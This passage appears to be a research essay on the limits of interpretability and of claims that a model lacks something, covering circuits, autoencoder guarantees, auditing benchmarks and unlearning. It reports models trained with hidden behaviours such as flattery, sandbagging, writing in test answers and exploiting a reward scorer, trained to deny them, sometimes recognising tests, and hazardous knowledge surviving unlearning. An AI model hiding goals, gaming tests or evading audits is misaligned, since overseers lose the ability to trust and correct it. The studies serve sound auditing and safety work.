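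The smallest circuit in the study is probably an example. It has three connections, which run from the input to the first feed-forward block, from there to the values of one late attention head, and from that head to the output. This circuit chooses the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. Nothing feeds the head's queries or keys, so the head has no basis for attending to one word more than another. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the scores of names it attends to. The circuit therefore probably lowers a name's score each time the name occurs, so it lowers the score of "John" twice. In the intact model, the same head does attend to some words more than others.

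Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections are not essential. When they banned all three, the search found no circuit more than 80 per cent accurate on the full task, but it did find accurate ones after they separated the sentences by the order of the names. This is weak evidence, because the order never changes within each group, so a circuit can succeed by always choosing the first name, or always the second, without identifying the indirect object.

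Stricter requirements also made the circuits more alike. With a different search method, circuits that only had to favour the right name overlapped by as little as 6 per cent, while those that had to reproduce GPT-2's probabilities for the whole vocabulary overlapped by at least 34 per cent. Some of the rival circuits therefore passed only because the test was so lenient.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why dissimilar circuits should exist. They assume that each connection adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable total effects, at least two circuits must have almost the same effect. If there are enough additional circuits, some such pair will also share few connections. The small difference in their scores doesn't change the model's answer if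 that answer's score leads by a wide enough margin.

The experiments are better evidence for rival circuits than the theorem is, because the theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It leaves out the normalisation steps in a transformer and treats the effects of connections as linear. It also assumes that the circuits' scores stay close to the full model's, whereas the counting argument shows only that two circuits are close to each other. The counting argument also gets weaker as the test includes more prompts. In the theorem's simplified version, GPT-2 small has 156 connections and so fewer than 10⁴⁷ circuits. If researchers could distinguish just ten levels of effect on each prompt, 47 prompts would allow 10⁴⁷ combinations, and counting would no longer guarantee that two circuits match.

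### What a formal guarantee covers

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which researchers use as readable substitutes for parts of a model. Its formal result is about a program that checks how far a substitute can be from the original. The program takes one layer of the model, a box of activation vectors around the one the model computed for some sentence, and a number δ. If the program accepts δ, no entry of the substitute's output differs from the original's by more than δ for any vector in the box. Despite its title, the paper does not prove that interpretability is impossible.

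This guarantee works in only one direction, since the program may fail to approve a true bound. The guarantee also covers only one layer at a time. Extending it to the whole model would require each layer's possible outputs to fit inside the next layer's box, and the box for layer 6 of GPT-2 was still about five times too small.

Ladner and Althoff also tested how much the readable features change when the text is reworded. They replaced single words with dictionary synonyms and compared the 20 strongest features before and after in five models. The average overlap was between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the type of substitute. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.13 and 0.54. Some of this change may be correct, because dictionary synonyms often alter the meaning. GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21 per cent of the single-word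 replacements.

In the paper's most alarming example, the biology features disappear for a request about how someone could "culture a sample" with equipment bought online, so a safety auditor who relied on them would approve the request. Ladner and Althoff produced this effect by searching the region around the activations of paraphrases for a vector that suppressed those features. Replacing "someone" with "somebody" did not cause it, and there may be no sentence that produces the vector.

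Retraining GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder to improve the guarantee reduced the proven error by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box. Even if the error were tiny, more than one explanation could fit, because dictionaries trained from different random starts can reconstruct the same activations with different features.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

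*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The paper's example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Rung | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Information about refusal is present in that layer |
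| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect on the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the safeguards, a specific change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked in that case |

A probe can predict refusal because an earlier layer influences both the probed activations and the refusal. An intervention that works on the tested prompts may fail on a new kind of attack. Knowing what would have changed the model's response to one prompt isn't enough to know what would change its response to others without a further account of how the model works.

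Researchers can test a counterfactual claim about a particular activation by rerunning the network on the same prompt with that activation changed. Because later components may compensate for the change (self-repair), researchers have to state whether those components are allowed to respond. Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which is too pessimistic about claims of this kind. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. To find out what a model would have done if it had not recognised a request as harmful, researchers must know which change to the activations removes that recognition and nothing else.

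Researchers can learn which concept a feature represents only if their data separate that concept from others. If every favourable text in a dataset is about films and every unfavourable one is about restaurants, no analysis of that dataset can distinguish a feature for sentiment from a feature for topic. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

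Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence allows. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could suggest a higher rung than the method had reached. Their count relies on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) checked ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions its causal claims needed. The papers often offered a good faithfulness score or ablation result instead. Two people who checked 30 papers found a similar pattern, though some of the counts depended on the coding rules.

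Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a practical test carries over to new situations only if the test has ruled out the explanations that would fail there. This is their answer to the objection that an explanation only has to be useful. They accept that some tasks need less certainty than others. Researchers can classify texts using features that are linear mixtures of the real ones. Steering a model may only require finding the group of dimensions that a concept occupies, but editing one piece of knowledge without disturbing others requires the individual features.

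### Faithful explanations at different levels

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that whether an explanation is faithful is still a matter of fact. A network that performs well on new inputs has learned regularities from its training data, and the steps by which it uses them are already an explanation of its behaviour, even if nobody has extracted it. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. Matching the outputs is not enough, because a lookup table can give the same sums as a network that adds by carrying digits.

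To compare an explanation's intermediate values with activations, however, researchers have to supply a map between them, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that almost any explanation will match if the map is unrestricted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers can interpret a network only at a scale of precision they choose, using a measure of precision they also choose. Researchers must also choose which maps to permit. Once they have made these choices, whether a given explanation is faithful has an objective answer, although more than one explanation may be faithful.

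Several explanations can also be true together because they answer different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The network with neurons *p* and *q* can be explained in all three ways: it detects whether exactly one input is on, it does so by comparing two numbers, and particular weights produce those numbers. Physics has two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities and make the same predictions, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks could be related in a similar way. "Either but not both" and "one without the other" are not related in this way as accounts of *p* and *q*, because each made a wrong prediction when someone changed a single number.

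## What it takes to show that something is absent

One wrong prediction was enough to reject each account of *p* and *q*. Similarly, one good counterexample is enough to refute an absence claim (a claim that a model lacks some representation, mechanism, knowledge or goal). Supporting such a claim is much harder, because it covers every possible prompt and every place and form in which the network might hold what is claimed to be absent.

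### How a search can miss

A feature may be present in a form that the method can't detect. Suppose a model stores "yes" as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) in two entries of its residual stream, and "no" as (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Neither entry alone predicts the answer, and a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. But the product of the two entries is 1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no". The Jacobian lens similarly misses concepts that no single token expresses.

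A search can also miss information that is spread over many components. Shone and Dunlap tested 18 facts in a language model, and for 15 of them they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove the fact, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work. A researcher who switched off one neuron at a time might see almost no effect from any of them and conclude that the model had not stored the fact.

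An audit can miss a behaviour because none of its prompts trigger it. One model in Shone and Dunlap's study had learned to bring up Israeli food only when the date was 2027. None of the prompts in their audit mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared. An audit can also miss something by searching the wrong layer. Even an attribution graph that covers every layer leaves out inactive features and whatever its error nodes contain.

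### What a null result is worth

A search that finds nothing still counts for something, and how much depends on how often the method succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 models have a certain feature, and a method detects it in 60 per cent of those. The method finds 120 cases and misses 80. If it never raises a false alarm, it also finds nothing in the 800 models without the feature. That makes 880 null results, of which 80, or 9 per cent, are wrong. For any one model, a null result has lowered the probability of the feature from 20 to 9 per cent. If the method detected 95 per cent of cases, it would miss only 10, and the probability would fall to about 1 per cent. In general,

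P(present after a null) = π(1 − *d*) / (π(1 − *d*) + 1 − π)

where π is the probability before the search and *d* is the detection rate.

How much a null shows depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who initially gave the feature a 50 per cent chance of being present would still give it 29 per cent after a null from the 60 per cent method. False alarms also weaken a null. If the method also falsely detected the feature in half of the models without it, there would be only 480 nulls, and 80 of them, or 17 per cent, would be wrong.

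Researchers rarely know the detection rate for real models. To measure it, they would need models known to have the feature, including ones where it is hard to find. But the known cases are those that some method has already found, and these are probably easier to detect.

Behavioural tests can at least put an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves. If it misbehaves on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* random trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. So after *n* trials with no cases, researchers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,000 trials the limit is 0.3 per cent, which would still allow 300,000 cases a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations.

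This limit applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the trials. A million clean trials with no prompt mentioning the year 2027 would put the rate below three in a million for prompts of that kind, but wouldn't help predict what the model does in 2027. The trials must also be independent, so 1,000 rewordings of one question don't count as 1,000 trials. If the test detects only 60 per cent of occurrences, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*.

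### Planting a behaviour and asking others to find it

Researchers can measure a detection rate by training a behaviour into a model and counting how often auditors who haven't been told about it find it. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The fourth team, which did not find it, had no access to the model's weights or training data. In another exercise that year, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only exchange text with the models could not identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose.

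Exercises with human teams are slow, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the exercise. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to admit it. The agent chatted with each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

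The results depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents describing it were the easiest to audit. The hardest had learned it from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing. On those, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain chat. Sometimes the agent had the evidence and missed it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

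Shone and Dunlap used a stronger auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, on 68 models, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 without. One version had access only to the models' outputs. A second could also amplify the change that the extra training had made to a model, and a third could read its neurons as well. The third version identified the Israeli food behaviour in all three attempts, although the model never displayed it.

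Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether planted behaviours are unrealistically easy to find. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle did much worse when they had mixed the quirk into the data for one of the model's normal training stages. It also did worse on distilled models, which had learned the quirk by imitating the outputs of a model that already had it.

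The last column of the table applies the earlier calculation, starting from a probability of 20 per cent.

| Models and method | Behaviour found | Probability left after a null |
|---|---|---|
| 56 Llama models, chat only | 35.5% | 14% |
| The same models, best tool | 58.0% | 10% |
| The hardest of those models, average over tools | 22.2% | 16% |
| 58 altered models, outputs only | 40% | 13% |
| The same models, also pushed in the direction of their training | 61% | 9% |
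| The same models, with neuron readings as well | 75% | 6% |
| Small models trained directly, activation oracle | 41.1% | 13% |
| Small models with the quirk mixed into normal training, activation oracle | 10.8% | 18% |
| Small distilled models, activation oracle | 16.3% | 17% |

In most rows, a failed search should hardly change anyone's mind. The last column also slightly overstates how much it should, because it assumes no false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent always made ten guesses, and all of their models had something to find, so their benchmark doesn't measure how well an auditor can recognize a model with nothing to find. Shone and Dunlap's design is better for measuring that because it includes ten clean models.

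A planted behaviour can also be weaker than its label suggests, and auditors who find nothing might then be right. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller Qwen models that Sheshadri and colleagues had released alongside the Llama ones. Only seven passed the screening, which required a model to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered Qwen model did.

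Nobody has measured how well these methods find behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues expect those to be harder to find than planted ones, because the narrow extra training used to plant a behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. The results of Szablewski and colleagues support this, though their models had only about a billion parameters. They also generally got their best results by comparing the altered model with the original, and a newly trained commercial model often has no original without the behaviour to compare it with. However, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning, and a model with an accidental behaviour might not resist, which would make the behaviour easier to find. The success rates measured on planted behaviours are probably too high for subtle behaviours, but nobody can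 say by how much.

No auditing method can be guaranteed to find everything. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some kinds of model can contain planted behaviours that no efficient test will detect.

### Knowledge that only seemed to be gone

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to attack computer systems. The usual evidence that it worked is a null result, in which the model no longer answers questions it used to get right. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

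Researchers tested 23 models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When asked to pick A, B, C or D, as in the normal version of the test, some of the models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the knowledge seemed to be gone. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

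Guessing would put the right answer first only a quarter of the time. The fair baseline is probably somewhat higher, because the wording of a right answer can make it more probable even for a model that doesn't know the fact. Still, a majority is a lot for 14 models that had supposedly lost the knowledge, and Shone and Dunlap's neuron measurements also pointed to suppression. For the other nine models, the second test also found no sign of the knowledge. They may have lost it or may hold it in a form that neither test reveals.

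Which test reveals the remaining knowledge depends on the unlearning method. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that made a small Qwen model comply with 91.4 per cent fewer hazardous requests but lowered its accuracy on WMDP-cyber, a multiple-choice test, only from 49.32 to 48.01 per cent. The test detected knowledge that the model's refusals had hidden, whereas the same kind of test missed such knowledge in Shone and Dunlap's study.

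Other researchers have found the same gap. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describe a Microsoft Research study in which models seemed to have forgotten information on standard tests but gave different results when researchers changed the questions. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 per cent of tests. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (September 2026) warns that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods generally leave the knowledge in the model's hidden representations. That is plausible, but 14 models out of 23 are not enough to establish it for every method.

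The best objection to this research comes from Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. They found that some tests put substantial new information into the model, so knowledge that seems to return may have been taught again. The objection doesn't apply to ranking four answers by probability, which involves no further training. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had guarded against it in 2024 by training the model further and then testing it only on facts that the new material neither contained nor implied. Accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about that work, argues that this test sets a stricter standard than resistance to probes and trick prompts, because someone may later find a better prompt.

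Even perfect behaviour on every test question wouldn't show that a skill is absent. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* discusses an experiment that trained models to copy the outputs of a model that had never learned a certain skill. A model that once had the skill could match those outputs and still relearn it quickly, while one that started from random weights learned it slowly. As with the two adding programs, the models produced the same outputs from different internal states.

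### What can support an absence claim

The most secure absence claims rest on proofs. Take a single unit that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers yes when *w*₁A + *w*₂B is greater than a threshold *t*. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off the answer is no, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only A on the answer is yes, so *w*₁ > *t*.
- With only B on the answer is yes, so *w*₂ > *t*.
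- With both on the answer is no, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

The second and third conditions give *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*, and 2*t* is at least *t* because *t* isn't negative. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights works. The argument covers every possible unit of this kind, so nobody has to search through them. It also explains why the linear probe could not read the "yes" and "no" stored in two entries.

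Barez and colleagues recall that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied limits like this in 1969, and that their results contributed to a temporary decline in neural network research. Adding a second layer to the network removes the limit. Proofs about a transformer's architecture need the same care, because the fixed number of layers limits what a model can do in a single pass, but not what a system can do by running the model repeatedly and feeding its earlier output back in.

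For a small network, researchers can check every input. A network that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 has about 17 million possible inputs, which a computer can check quickly. Llama has about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible inputs of just three tokens, which would take 67 years to check at a million a second. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs, using small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. They proved lower bounds on accuracy, which also limit hidden failures. If a model is provably right on 95 per cent of all lists, a secret trigger can make it fail on at most 5 per cent. Understanding how the models worked made the proofs shorter, but the bounds became looser, partly because small unexplained errors added up. These proofs are about outputs, so they cannot rule out a representation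 that the model contains but never uses.

Developers can also try to keep knowledge out of a model from the start. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for removing dangerous material from the training data, because current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile retraining. Anthropic has tested an alternative called GRAM, which trains such knowledge into a separate module that developers can delete. Deleting the module worked about as well as never training on the data. But Anthropic has not tried GRAM on its largest models, and it measured only how well the models predicted text, not how well they did on real tasks. A filter can miss documents, and some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. A developer's knowledge of the training is still good evidence, because it doesn't depend on the same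 tests as a search of the finished model.

When proof is impossible and the training offers no guarantee, one can only combine null results from methods with known detection rates. Suppose there is a 20 per cent probability that something is present, and two methods each detect 60 per cent of cases. If they miss independently, two null results lower that probability to about 4 per cent. If they always miss the same cases, the first null result lowers it to about 9 per cent and the second adds nothing. Ten linear probes on neighbouring layers are closer to missing the same cases than to missing independently.

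Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", roughly a harmful tendency that runs through most of a model's behaviour without anyone having noticed, is very unlikely in its models. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, deliberately bad training processes, the training processes actually used and an assessment of the models themselves. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they could not easily all be wrong for the same reason. But Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine both the assessment and the experience with earlier models. For misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low, which is wise because an audit can easily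 miss a trigger like the year 2027.

### "No planning inside" and "no understanding inside"

Whether language models plan can be tested once "plan" is defined. Suppose a model plans when it represents something it will write later and this affects what it writes first. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when it represented "rabbit" before starting the line that ended with it. Newport's statement that a deployed model "doesn't plot or plan" is therefore false on this definition if it is meant to cover language models in general. The LessWrong commenter's argument that a plan has "nowhere to put" itself except the text fails for the same reason.

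This refutation doesn't show that models plan often or far ahead. Planning a rhyme is different from secretly planning to mislead developers over many conversations, and the rhyme experiments are hardly evidence that models do the latter. Given the detection rates measured so far, audits that find no such plan aren't strong evidence against one either. Researchers have established short-range planning in some tasks, but whether models plan in other tasks or further ahead is unknown.

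Planning can be defined more strictly, as comparing several options and choosing the best. Researchers could still test for this by looking for the options and for whatever selects between them. But if someone says that planning requires wanting something, and that no machine can want anything, further experiments on activations won't help, because the disagreement is then about what the word means.

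The claim that a model has "no understanding inside" raises this problem sooner, because it depends on what "understanding" means. A useful check is whether two people who agreed about every activation and every intervention could still disagree about the claim. If understanding means storing a fact in a form that the model can combine with others to answer a question, they would soon agree. Haiku meets that standard when it uses Texas to get from Dallas to Austin, so the general denial is false in this sense. If understanding also requires a correct account of one's own method, Haiku did not understand its addition, since it described carrying the 1 and left out the two pathways it used. Both conclusions apply to particular tasks and could differ for another model.

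These experiments can't answer the question under some other meanings of "understand". In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle argued that this person doesn't understand Chinese, and that running a program isn't enough to make a computer understand it either. He meant the argument to apply to every program, so researchers couldn't weaken it by finding a circuit or support it by failing to find one. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reached a related conclusion in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, such as a speaker's intention, and argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn this relation.

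These are serious arguments, and interpretability doesn't refute them. But they are about what understanding requires, and nobody reached them by looking inside a model. Someone persuaded by Searle should make the philosophical claim that no program could understand anything just by running. Saying that researchers have looked inside language models and found nothing like understanding is a claim about the results of a search. If understanding has its ordinary meaning of using what one knows to work out an answer, researchers have found it.
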